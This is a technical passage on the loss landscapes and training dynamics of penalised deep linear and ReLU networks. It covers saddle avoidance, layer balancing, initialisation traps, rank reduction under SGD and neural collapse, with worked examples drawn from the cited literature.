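The weight penalty keeps gradient descent in a region of bounded curvature when the step size η is small enough. Because the squared error is never negative, a network with loss F at most c has squared weights that sum to at most c/λ, so its weights lie within a distance R = √(c/λ) of the origin. Let K be the largest absolute Hessian eigenvalue within a distance 2R of the origin. The gradient is zero at the origin, so its norm is at most KR at any such network, and a step with η below 1/K moves the weights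 by less than R. The whole step stays within 2R of the origin, where K bounds the curvature, so the loss falls by at least (η/2)‖∇F‖². The new loss is still at most c, so the same argument applies to every later step.

For (ab − 1)² + 0.1(a² + b²) and a starting loss of at most 1, R is about 3.16 and K is about 122, which guarantees convergence for learning rates up to about 0.008. This limit is cautious, since the largest curvature at the minima is only 3.6. The safe learning rate depends on c, the bound on the starting loss. For any bounded set of starting points, some rate works for the whole set, but no rate works for every start that a Gaussian distribution could produce.

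The weights converge to a single critical point. Because the loss cannot fall forever, the gradient must go to zero. The critical points of F form continuous families, so the weights could still drift along one of them, but a theorem of Łojasiewicz rules this out because F is a polynomial. Wendin and Altafini describe the same argument for unpenalised networks.

### Why it almost never ends at a strict saddle

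Near a critical point, one step of gradient descent with a small step size η multiplies the displacement from that point by approximately I − ηH, where H is the Hessian. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, the displacement is multiplied by about 1 − ηh, so it shrinks if h is positive and grows if h is negative. To converge to a strict saddle, the weights must approach it with almost no component along the directions of negative curvature. The nearby points from which they converge lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space, which has zero volume.

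The same holds for starts farther away. With η below 1/K, every factor 1 − ηh is positive, so the update is locally invertible, and the set of points that reach a zero-volume set after any given number of steps also has zero volume. Countably many small neighbourhoods cover all the strict saddles, including the continuous families, and a countable union of zero-volume sets has zero volume. Lee and colleagues proved the general theorem in *First-order methods almost always avoid strict saddle points* (2019). Chen and colleagues rely on it, as do Wang and Jacot.

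In the example with two scalar weights, the sum a + b satisfies, under gradient flow,

d(a + b)/dt = (1.8 − 2ab)(a + b),

so it never changes sign. Starts with a + b > 0 converge to the minimum where both weights are positive, and starts with a + b < 0 converge to the other minimum. Only starts with a + b exactly zero converge to the saddle at the origin, and they form a line in the plane.

With two layers, every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle. Gradient descent therefore reaches a global minimum with probability 1 if the starting weights are drawn from a distribution with a density. If all the weights start at zero, they stay at zero, whatever the target.

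With three or more layers, the same argument guarantees only that gradient descent reaches a local minimum. Wang and Jacot note that gradient descent from a Gaussian initialization has a positive probability of reaching each local minimum.

The guarantee fails at the exceptional penalty strengths, where non-strict saddles appear. For (abc − 1)² + λ(a² + b² + c²) with λ ≈ 0.472, a start at (1, 1, 1) converges to the non-strict saddle. After a long time t, each weight is still about 1/(3t) away from its final value. The curvature in the directions perpendicular to (1, 1, 1) is positive, so nearby unbalanced starts also converge to the saddle, and the set of such starts has positive volume. If λ is 0.0001 above the exceptional value, the saddle is gone and the weights go to zero, but they take about 160 units of time, or 16,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, to pass the place where it was.

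### Avoiding a saddle can take a long time

Under gradient flow, a displacement along a direction with eigenvalue −h grows like e^(ht), so it takes 13.8/h units of time to grow from 10⁻⁶ to 1. With one hidden unit, Y = diag(3, 2.99) and λ = 0.1, the saddle that keeps the singular value 2.99 has h = 0.02. Escaping it takes about 690 units of time, or 69,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

Delays at successive saddles can also compound. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017), Du and colleagues constructed functions on which gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the dimension, even from an ordinary random start. On these functions, gradient descent passes a series of saddles. While it is near one saddle, it also moves closer to the surface of points from which it would converge to the next, so each escape takes longer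 than the last by a constant factor.

Delays do not compound in this way in a wide two-layer network. Near every saddle that omits a singular value y above λ, the weights for y grow at the rate 2(y − λ), so time spent near one saddle shortens the time needed to escape the next. In deeper penalised networks, small weights can shrink while gradient descent is near a saddle.

Random noise prevents the exponential delays. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017), Jin and colleagues add a small random perturbation whenever the gradient is small. The method finds a point where the gradient is below ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρε), where ρ measures how fast the Hessian can change. The number of steps grows like 1/ε² and depends on the dimension only through logarithmic factors. If every saddle has an eigenvalue of −γ or lower, ε must be of order γ² to exclude them all, so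 the bound on the number of steps grows like 1/γ⁴. The guarantee is useful only if the same positive γ works for every saddle.

Without a penalty, no such γ exists, even for two layers. Take Y = diag(3, 1) and one hidden unit with incoming weights (0, g) and outgoing weights (0, 1/g). The unit fits the 1 instead of the 3, so this is a strict saddle with loss 9 for every g. Its lowest Hessian eigenvalue is

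T − √(T² + 32), where T = g² + 1/g².

This is −4 for g = 1, about −0.16 for g = 10 and about −0.0016 for g = 100. Rescaling the layers makes the escape direction as flat as we like without changing the loss.

A penalty removes this freedom because critical points must be balanced, which here allows only g = 1 or −1. With a penalty and two layers, the negative curvature at every saddle is at least twice the smallest gap between any two of the following values: λ and the distinct singular values above it. For Y = diag(3, 1), λ = 0.1 and two hidden units, every saddle has a Hessian eigenvalue of −1.8 or lower. With three or more layers, the negative curvature also has a lower bound away from the exceptional strengths. But if the network has a saddle with a chain at its small root and no other escape direction, this bound is at most 2(L − 2)λ, so it goes to zero as the penalty gets weaker.

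### The layers become balanced during training

Balance also develops along the way to a critical point. Write the gradient for layer l as 2G_l + 2λW_l, where G_l comes from the error, and let D = W_lW_lᵀ − W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} be the imbalance between two neighbouring layers. Under gradient flow, the error terms in the derivative of D cancel just as they do in the proof of the balance condition, which leaves

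dD/dt = −4λD, so D(t) = e^(−4λt)·D(0).

The calculation holds for any data and any differentiable loss because the error depends on the weights only through M. It requires the two layers to have the same penalty strength.

Without a penalty, D stays constant. Wendin and Altafini list this among the conservation laws of gradient flow and count up to d(d + 1)/2 conserved quantities for a hidden layer of width d, or 528 for 32 units. An unpenalised network that starts balanced can therefore reach only balanced saddles, so it avoids the arbitrarily flat ones.

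Gradient descent with a finite step gives nearly the same result. The imbalance after one step is

(1 − 2ηλ)²D + 4η²(G_lG_lᵀ − G_{l+1}ᵀG_{l+1}),

so the decay competes with an error term of order η².

The imbalance between the weights often decays much more slowly than the network fits the data. For example, if the loss is (ab − 1)² + 0.01(a² + b²) and the weights (a, b) start at (3, 0), they first move to about (3.02, 0.33), where the product is close to 1. Near this point, the error shrinks like e^(−18t), so it falls a hundredfold in about 0.25 units of time. The imbalance a² − b² starts at 9 and shrinks like e^(−0.04t), so the same reduction takes 115 units. With a learning rate of 0.01, these times correspond to 25 and 11,500 steps. During the second phase, the weights slide along the valley ab ≈ 1 and the loss falls from about 0.092 to 0.020.

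Wang and Jacot describe the same two phases for matrix completion. When the penalty is small enough, gradient descent first behaves as if there were no penalty and finds a matrix that fits the observed entries. It then reduces the size of the weights while preserving the fit.

### Small starting weights

With two layers, a network can start with weights as small as we like. For a singular value y above λ and two balanced weights of size w, the product m = w² follows

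dm/dt = 4m(y − λ − m).

The part of the learned matrix for a singular value y grows exponentially at first and levels off at y − λ. For Y = diag(3, 1), λ = 0.1 and starting weights of 0.001, the part for the singular value 3 reaches half its final size after 1.28 units of time, and the part for 1 after 3.81. Wendin and Altafini describe learning the singular values from largest to smallest as typical of training from small weights. From larger weights, a network learns all the singular values at about the same time.

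With three layers and equal weights w, the equation is

dw/dt = 2w(yw − λ − w⁴).

When the weight is below the barrier at w ≈ λ/y, the penalty shrinks it to zero. Without a penalty, the weight always grows, but growth from a small initial value w₀ takes about 1/(2yw₀) units of time.

The table gives the time until the weights reach 0.5 for y = 1.

| Starting weight | Two layers, λ = 0.01 | Three layers, no penalty | Three layers, λ = 0.01 |
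|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.02 | 1.7 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 3.2 | 499 | Never |

The last row shows both effects of depth. The third layer makes the start of training 150 times slower, and adding the penalty makes training fail permanently instead of only delaying it.

Matrices of any width have a trap similar to the one for balanced scalar weights. If w² now stands for the average of the squared layer norms, the loss exceeds its value at the origin by at least Lλw² − 2y₁w^L. This bound peaks at w = (λ/y₁)^(1/(L−2)), where it equals (L − 2)λw². If a network starts inside this radius and its loss exceeds the loss at the origin by less than the peak value, it cannot cross the radius, because its loss would have to rise. Every non-zero critical point lies outside the radius, so the network converges to zero. For three layers, this covers every start with w up to just under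 half of λ/y₁.

Ordinary starting weights are much larger than λ/y₁, which is usually far below 1. For example, a 32 × 32 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.1 has a norm of about 3.2. But a start outside the trap can still lead to zero weights if the layers are unbalanced. For the loss (abc − 1)² + 0.1(a² + b² + c²), if a starts at 1 and b = c starts small, then b and c at first grow at the rate 2(a − 0.1), while the penalty shrinks a like e^(−0.2t). From (1, 0.001, 0.001), b and c catch up with a when all three are about 0.3, and the network reaches the global minimum. From (1, 0.00001, 0.00001), b and c only reach about 0.008 before a drops below 0.1, and then all three weights go to zero.

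When Y has several singular values, the size of the initial weights can determine the rank of the solution. For Y = diag(2, 1, 0.2), λ = 0.1 and three diagonal layers, the barriers for the values 2 and 1 are at diagonal weights of 0.050 and 0.100. If all the diagonal weights start at 0.12, the network fits both values and reaches the global minimum, with a loss of 0.80. If they start at 0.07, it fits only the 2 and stops at a spurious minimum with a loss of 1.51. If they start at 0.04, the weights converge to zero, with a loss of 5.04.

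Starting from large weights can cause the opposite error. The loss (abc − 1)² + 0.45(a² + b² + c²) has its global minimum at the origin, but gradient flow from (1, 1, 1) converges to a spurious non-zero minimum.

### How fast it converges near the end

Near a critical point, the speed of gradient descent depends on how quickly the gradient shrinks as the weights approach that point. Chen and colleagues prove that, for wide networks and whitened data, the distance from nearby weights to the set of critical points is at most a constant κ times the size of the gradient. The result excludes certain exceptional penalty strengths and, for two layers penalized equally, strengths equal to a singular value of Y.

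The bound leads to a convergence rate in two steps. The loss differs from its value F* at the nearby critical points by at most (K/2) times the squared distance, and therefore by at most (Kκ²/2)‖∇F‖². A gradient step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇F‖², so

F(new) − F* ≤ (1 − η/(Kκ²))·(F(old) − F*).

The gap shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence, because a plot of the gap on a logarithmic scale is a straight line.

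Chen and colleagues contrast this with earlier analyses of unpenalised networks, which needed special starting weights and covered only convergence to a global minimum. Their bound applies near any critical point and to any first-order method that meets two conditions: every step lowers the loss in proportion to the step's squared length, and the gradient after the step is at most proportional to the step's length. They also use the bound to show that a variant of Newton's method converges quadratically, meaning that the error is roughly squared at each step.

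The proof must handle critical points that form continuous families. Chen and colleagues show that there are finitely many families and that they are at least a fixed distance apart, so a network near one family is not near another. For Y = diag(2, 1, 0.2) with three layers and λ = 0.1, that distance is about 0.05, the smallest gap between the possible chain weights 0, 0.050, 0.100, 0.964 and 1.243.

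The constant factor can be very close to 1. Near the origin of a deep network, the norm of the gradient is about 2λ times the distance to the origin, so κ is at least about 1/(2λ). The same applies at other minima to the weights of idle hidden units, which only the penalty pulls to zero. With λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.00045, halving these weights takes about 7.7 million steps.

At the excluded penalty strengths, the distance to the minimum shrinks more slowly than by any constant factor per step. For example, with two scalar weights and λ = y, balanced weights follow dw/dt = −2w³, so after a long time t each is about 1/(2√t). Getting ten times closer to the minimum at zero therefore takes a hundred times as long.

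### Experiments on convergence

Chen and colleagues tested the rate with these values of λ and the learning rate. Their networks had 10 inputs, 20 outputs, hidden layers of width 32, and two, four or six weight matrices. They drew the entries of Y from a standard Gaussian distribution, computed a critical point from their formula and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. They then ran gradient descent until the squared gradient norm was at most 10⁻⁶ and the loss changed by at most 10⁻⁷ per step.

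When gradient descent started near a global minimum, the loss gap fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale for networks with two, four and six layers. When it started near a critical point with a loss of about 0.68, the two-layer network escaped and reached a loss of 0.0093, close to the global minimum, but the four-layer and six-layer networks stayed at about 0.68.

These runs tested only the fast directions of convergence. Near the global minimum, the final losses were about 0.0000085, 0.0000297 and 0.0000477 above the true minimum for two, four and six layers. The penalty on the added noise alone is about 0.0000096, 0.0000301 and 0.0000506, so most of the noise was probably still in the weights when the runs stopped. The plots do not show this gap because they measure the loss relative to the last step instead of the true minimum.

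The four-layer network may also have stopped before it could escape. Judging by its loss, the critical point seems to omit one singular value of about 0.82. As in the example with one large weight, the outer layers' weights for that value grow if 0.82 times the gain of the middle layers exceeds λ. For noise of this size, the estimated gain with four layers is roughly 0.006, which is more than enough. The growth would take several hundred thousand steps to show, and the gradient would be small enough at the start to satisfy the stopping rule. With six layers, the estimated gain is about 0.00002, which is too small, so that network should stay at its critical point.

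Chen and colleagues also ran experiments outside the theorem's assumptions. They trained four-layer linear networks from the default random weights of the software library PyTorch, using inputs that were not whitened, and in some runs they added penalised bias terms. The loss again approached its final value at a linear rate. Convergence generally took more steps when the input matrix had a larger condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest.

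### Stochastic gradient descent can lower the rank

Full-batch gradient descent stays at the first local minimum it reaches. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random part of the data at each step, and the resulting noise can move it to another minimum. Wang and Jacot prove that in deep linear networks with weight penalties, SGD can move from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one but not back.

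The task is matrix completion, which means filling in a matrix's missing entries so that its rank is as low as possible. At each step, SGD draws one known entry at random, with replacement, and updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on that entry plus the penalty. The theorem applies to networks with at least three layers, and hidden layers wide enough to represent any matrix, when the penalty and learning rate are small.

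For each rank r, there is a region of weights that are bounded, nearly balanced and nearly of rank r or less, and SGD never leaves this region once inside. From any starting point, SGD enters the region for r ≥ 1 within T steps with probability at least (r/d)^T, where d is the smaller of the input and output dimensions and T is of order 1/(ηλ), up to logarithmic factors. Since this bound holds from every starting point, SGD eventually enters the rank-one region with probability 1.

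SGD lowers the rank when it happens to draw entries from the same r columns for long enough. During that run, the error contributes no gradient to the weights that serve the other columns, so the penalty shrinks those weights almost to zero and the rank falls to about r.

Stochastic gradient descent cannot bring three balanced weights back across the barrier once they are below λ/y, where y is the largest target in the data, because a step on any example then shrinks them. With two layers there is no barrier, and any example with a target above λ makes small weights grow.

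This conflicts with a common model of SGD as gradient descent plus Gaussian noise. In this model, the weights can cross any barrier in either direction, and in the long run they spend most of their time at minima with low loss. Wang and Jacot conclude that the model is misleading here, because the rank of a minimum, not its loss, determines where SGD ends up.

The experiments use a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 in both diagonal entries, a small number ε in one off-diagonal entry and the other entry unknown. Filling in 1/ε gives a matrix of rank one, and any other number gives rank two. With ε = 0.25, three layers and a weak penalty λ, the rank-one solution has a loss of about 7.9λ, while a rank-two solution that fills in about 0.5 has a loss of about 5.9λ. A jump from the rank-two minimum to the rank-one minimum therefore increases the penalised loss. For small ε, gradient descent almost always ends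 at rank two.

For ε = 0.25, Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network of width 100 with λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2, after a gentler first 500 steps. The rank of the output dropped to one after about 2,000 steps. At various points in training, they copied the network and trained each copy further with λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.02, so that it could fit the data closely. Copies made before the drop in rank filled in the unknown entry wrongly, while later copies filled it in correctly.

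In another test, with ε = 0.2, they alternated between periods when the penalty and learning rate were both high and periods when both were low. All the jumps happened in the high periods. With ε = 0.1, none of the five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

The theorem does not explain how soon these jumps came. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2, the penalty shrinks weights by about 4 per cent per step, so a tenfold reduction takes 57 steps. Two of the three known entries are in the same column, and the probability of drawing only those two for 57 steps is about 10⁻¹⁰. A jump within 2,000 steps must have come from a more ordinary sequence of draws. For this penalty and width, the theorem also requires a learning rate below about 10⁻¹³, far smaller than the 0.2 used in the runs. The runs are therefore separate evidence that jumps occur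 at practical learning rates. They use a very small problem, which Wang and Jacot chose because gradient descent fails on it and SGD can succeed.

They point out further limits. The proof needs independent draws, but engineers usually shuffle the data and use every example once per pass, which in many problems rules out long runs of draws from the same columns. The expected waiting time can also be "absurdly large". And since SGD ends at rank one regardless of the rank needed to fit the data, an engineer who wants a higher-rank solution has to stop training before the rank falls too far.

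## Does the picture carry over to nonlinear networks?

The picture carries over only in part. With three or more weight matrices and a weight penalty, the origin is still a local minimum for the usual activation functions. The guarantee that a penalised two-layer network has no spurious minima does not extend to ReLU units unless the network is extremely wide. The guarantee does hold in a simplified model of a classifier's last layer, where it explains a pattern called neural collapse.

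### When a nonlinear network acts like a linear one

The activation function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and tanh(z) is close to z when z is near zero. For example, tanh(0.1) is about 0.0997, while tanh(1) is about 0.76. A tanh network with small weights therefore computes nearly the same function as a linear network with the same weights. Swish, which is z/(1 + e^(−z)), is close to z/2 near zero, so a Swish layer with small inputs acts like a linear layer that halves its signal.

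ReLU, which is max(z, 0), has a kink at zero, so no straight line approximates it there. But the trap at the origin needs less than an approximation. ReLU, tanh and Swish all satisfy |σ(z)| ≤ |z|, so without bias terms the length of the network's output is at most the length of the input times the product of the layer norms. If c is the average over the training examples of input length times target length, the loss exceeds its value at the origin by at least

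Lλw² − 2cw^L,

where w² is the average of the squared layer norms. This is the bound for linear networks with c in place of y₁. With three or more layers it is positive for all small non-zero weights, so the origin is a local minimum whatever the data.

Ziyin and colleagues took the formula for the best linear network with one hidden layer, which has one free scale b, put the same weights into tanh, Swish and ReLU networks, and plotted the loss against b. The tanh curve stayed close to the linear one, and the Swish curve had a similar shape. The ReLU curve matched the linear one exactly on one side of b = 0 and differed from it on the other. All the curves had the same number of local minima at similar values of b. The comparison covers a single line through the space of weights, so it provides little evidence about directions off that line.

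Away from the origin, a ReLU network is linear in a different sense. Kamber and Parhi point out that ReLU divides the space of weights into cones, and that the network acts as a linear model inside each one. There, each hidden unit is on for a fixed set of training examples and off for the rest. Different examples can switch on different units, so the network can multiply them by different matrices. The theory of a single end-to-end matrix M therefore applies only if every example switches on the same units.

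ReLU networks also have only part of the symmetry behind the linear results. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so at a critical point the penalty makes the two weight vectors equal in length. But rotations that mix hidden units change the output, and the proof for two-layer linear networks uses them to find idle units.

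### Weak signals and strong penalties

In 2022, Ziyin and colleagues tested whether ordinary nonlinear networks get trapped at zero. They drew 1,000 inputs from a five-dimensional standard Gaussian distribution, used a linear function of the input as the target, and varied the strength of this signal. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units (three weight matrices), bias terms, and tanh or ReLU activations. The networks started from Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme that sets the size of the random starting weights according to the layer width, and trained for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. When the signal was weak enough, both networks ended at the trivial solution, which ignores the input, although linear regression did better than that solution at every positive signal strength.

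Their explanation is that standard starting weights lie inside the trap when the signal is well below λ/√d, where d is the hidden width. The linear theory suggests a simpler explanation, that outputting zero is the best solution for such weak signals. The inputs are almost whitened and there is one output, so the thresholds for three scalar weights apply. With λ = 0.01, a linear network has no critical point except the origin when the signal is below about 0.056, and the origin is the global minimum up to about 0.063. For 32 hidden units, λ/√d is only 0.0018, so better starting weights would not help a linear network at signals below that value. The experiment confirms that a penalty on three layers eliminates weak signals, but it doesn't distinguish trapped networks from networks at their global minimum.

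Their other test used ResNet18, an image classifier with about ten million weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under strong enough weight decay, it performed no better than a trivial model, as deep linear networks did. A linear regressor's performance never fell that far. With one weight matrix and whitened data, the penalty only shrinks the solution to Y/(1 + λ), which never reaches zero.

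ResNet18's skip connections add a block's input to its output, so the signal can bypass layers and the degree count for a plain product does not apply directly. Ziyin and colleagues argue that the network still has an effective depth between five and eighteen, because it applies a learned linear map wherever the layer size changes. The collapse is consistent with this argument but does not prove it, since a two-layer linear network also collapses to zero at a finite penalty strength.

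### Two-layer ReLU networks

The two-layer guarantee can fail with ReLU units, even in a small example. The inputs are 1 and −1, both with target 1, and the loss is the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, with λ = 0.1. A hidden ReLU unit with a positive incoming weight is active only on the input 1, and a unit with a negative one is active only on −1. The global minimum uses both kinds of unit, outputs 0.8 for each input, and has a loss of 0.36. If all units have positive incoming weights, the lowest possible loss is 0.68, with outputs of 0.8 for the input 1 and 0 for the input −1. If no unit has zero weights, small changes to the weights leave their signs unchanged, so this solution is a spurious local minimum. Adding more units with positive incoming weights does not lower this loss.

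Two parallel ReLU units contain an idle combination, as two parallel linear units do. Near that point, however, the combination can respond only to examples that already activate both units. A ReLU unit whose weights are exactly zero can grow into any activation pattern, so Haeffele and Vidal's argument still works for it.

In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) worked out how wide a network must be for such traps to become rare. They count activation cones, which are regions of weight space where each hidden unit is active on a fixed set of examples and each outgoing weight has a fixed sign. In the example above, each unit has four possible patterns, and a cone contains a global minimum only if its units include both useful patterns. With two units, 12.5 per cent of the cones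 meet this condition, rising to 89 per cent with ten and 99.4 per cent with twenty.

For n training examples in d dimensions, their theorem requires a width of order min(n^d, 2^n), up to a logarithmic factor. At that width, all but a small fraction of the cones contain a global minimum, and the loss restricted to a cone that contains one has no spurious minimum. The proof uses the fact that some global minimum has at most n + 1 active units. A cone contains a global minimum if it has enough units with the same patterns as those active units, and a random cone in a wide enough network almost always does.

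The required width is very large. With 100 examples in general position in five dimensions, each unit has about 15.7 million possible patterns. The need for large width is real, not just an artefact of the proof. If the inputs are perpendicular to each other and the penalty is not too strong, at most a fraction m/2^p of the cones contain a global minimum, where m is the width and p is the larger of the numbers of positive and negative targets. With 1,000 units and 20 positive targets among 40 examples, that is less than 0.1 per cent. Units never change their patterns during training on such data, so gradient flow from random starting weights of any size reaches a global minimum with probability at most m/2^p.

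Earlier work, which Boursier and colleagues extend, found that without a penalty, a width of order n/d is already enough to make cones with spurious minima rare. Boursier and colleagues explain the difference from the penalized case by the size of the set of global minima, because many networks fit the data exactly but very few do so with the smallest weights.

In experiments with Gaussian inputs and λ = 0.01, the fraction of cones with a global minimum approached 1 once the width passed the number of patterns. Below that width, spurious minima appeared in up to roughly a tenth of the cones, but in nearly all of them when the inputs were perpendicular. These are fractions of the number of cones, and cones can differ greatly in size. Kamber and Parhi add that even if almost all cones have no spurious minima, it does not follow that almost all local minima are global.

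A wide network can still miss the global minimum, because small starting weights can make all its active units point in the same direction. Boursier and colleagues construct data sets with as many examples as dimensions, at least three of each, whose targets come from a single linear function. While the weights are still tiny, every unit either turns towards one common direction or outputs zero on every example. The active units then grow together and fit the data as if they were a single unit. If the starting weights and the penalty are small enough, this happens with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m for m units. The result is never a global minimum for m ≥ 2, since units pointing in two directions reach a lower loss. But it is simpler, and Boursier and colleagues suggest that its sparsity may be useful in itself.

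In wide networks, this end point is usually a saddle, because the units that switched off have shrunk to zero and could lower the loss by growing again in a different direction. Gradient descent on a smooth loss almost never converges to a strict saddle, but that result does not cover ReLU networks, because ReLU has a kink at zero. A ReLU unit that is off for every example gets no gradient from the error, so the penalty shrinks it to zero from a whole region of starting weights.

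Large starting weights avoid the early alignment. The hidden units barely move while the network first fits the data, so their patterns are still nearly random when the penalty begins to reshape them. Boursier and colleagues expect their count of cones to be relevant here but have no proof. In their runs with 100 units and λ = 0.00001, a network with large starting weights fitted the data after about 1,000 passes, but the effective rank of its hidden weights stayed at its full value of 5 until about ten million passes, when it fell. With small starting weights, the rank fell within the first 1,000 passes.

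### Convergence of deeper networks

Chen and colleagues trained networks with four weight matrices and ReLU, leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero) or tanh activations. The networks had 10 inputs, 32 units per hidden layer, 16 outputs and penalised bias terms. The penalty strength was 0.00005 and the learning rate was 0.001. With all three activations, the gap between the current and final loss shrank by a roughly constant factor per step, as their theorem predicts for linear networks. They conjecture that the bound behind the theorem holds more widely.

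The test was easy because a linear network could already fit any targets. The input matrix was the 10 × 10 identity, so each of the ten training examples had a single non-zero input. As in the linear runs, the penalty alone acts too slowly for its effect to show, so the measured rate mainly describes the faster directions. The points where the networks stopped were not identified, so we can't tell whether spurious minima attracted any of them.

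### Neural collapse

When a classifier trains long past the point of fitting its data, the features (the outputs of the last hidden layer) of all examples in a class often converge to a single point. The points for different classes spread out symmetrically, and each row of the last weight matrix lines up with the point for its class. Researchers call this neural collapse.

The usual explanation is the model of Zhou and colleagues, which treats the features H as free weights. The two-layer theorem applies because the model's loss is ‖WH − Y‖² + λ(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²), where each column of Y has a 1 in the row of the correct class and zeros elsewhere.

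The collapse follows from the formula for the global minima. With ten classes of 100 examples each, Y has ten singular values, all equal to 10. If λ = 1 and there are at least ten features, each singular value shrinks to 9 in the output, so the output is 0.9 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The right singular vectors of Y with positive singular values are constant within each class, so all 100 examples of a class have the same features. The feature vectors of different classes are perpendicular and equally long because the singular values are equal. If the output layer has an unpenalised bias, the feature vectors form a slightly different symmetric arrangement.

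### Deeper versions, where low rank can win

Suppose that several linear layers follow the free features. All singular values of Y are equal, so the network keeps either all of them or none at the global minimum. If the penalty is weak enough that the network keeps them, neural collapse is still optimal, but the loss now also has a spurious local minimum at each lower rank.

ReLU layers change which rank is best. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, give an intuition that starts from a model in which only the last hidden layer has an activation function. The matrix

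1, −½, −½
−½, 1, −½
−½, −½, 1

has rank two, but ReLU turns it into the identity, which has rank three and separates three classes perfectly. Its singular values are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, while those of the identity are all 1. The table gives the smallest penalty for building each matrix as a product, counting the free features as one of the factors.

| Factors before the ReLU | Identity | Rank-two matrix |
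|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6λ | 6λ |
| 3 | 9λ | 7.86λ |
| 4 | 12λ | 9.80λ |

With two factors the penalties are equal, but with more factors the lower-rank matrix has the smaller penalty, because adding factors makes the penalty depend more on the rank and less on the size of the singular values.

When every hidden layer has a ReLU, as in the model that Súkeník and colleagues analyse, a low-rank solution can use the same trick only if the earlier layers' features stay non-negative, so that ReLU leaves them unchanged. They construct such solutions from graphs. Each class corresponds to an edge between two of r points, and each row of the intermediate matrices to one point, so r(r − 1)/2 classes need only rank r. Ten classes need rank five, whereas collapse needs rank ten. These solutions have a lower loss than solutions that collapse in every layer when there are three weight matrices after the features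 and at least ten classes, or four or more weight matrices and at least six classes. With two weight matrices or two classes, collapse is optimal. At every depth, optimal solutions still give examples of the same class the same features in the last layer.

Gradient descent often finds the low-rank solutions. With ten classes and four weight matrices, it reached intermediate ranks between 5 and 8 and a loss below that of collapse. In a ResNet20 classifier with five extra layers, trained with ordinary but strong weight decay, the third extra layer reached ranks of 8 to 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST handwritten digits. Weaker weight decay and wider layers led to collapse more often, even though collapse has a higher loss.

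Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extend the result to the cross-entropy loss. They also prove that the number of non-negligible singular values at a global minimum stays below a fixed bound as depth increases. They argue that collapse is nevertheless common because it is more prevalent on the loss surface than other types of critical point. This makes training more likely to end in collapse, but where it ends also depends on the starting weights.

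Free features are still a simplification, since a real network must compute its features from the data, using weights that are also penalised. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves within-class collapse for networks trained end to end, but the proof needs at least the last two layers to be linear, according to later work by the same group. That later work, *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025), covers networks with skip connections and layer normalisation, which rescales each feature vector to a fixed length. As such a network gets deeper, its global minima approach those of a model with free features of fixed length and a penalty on the last layer alone, and those minima are collapsed.

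Skip connections account for the difference from the 2024 result. In a plain network, every layer must carry the whole signal, and its weights are penalized for each direction they carry. With skip connections, a block with zero weights passes the features on unchanged, so only changes to the features add to the penalty. Spreading a change of size D over L blocks with one weight matrix each gives a total penalty of about L(D/L)² = D²/L, which vanishes as L grows. With two matrices per block, each step of size D/L adds about 2D/L, so the total stays near 2D. The theorem therefore allows a constant penalty strength for blocks with one matrix but requires a vanishing one for blocks with two.

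The theorem describes global minima and does not rule out spurious local minima. In the architecture it covers, though, the local minimum at the origin generally disappears. When all the penalised weights are zero, the last layer still receives features of fixed length. If those features correlate with the labels, some small change to the last layer's weights improves the fit at first order and raises the penalty only at second order, so the loss falls.
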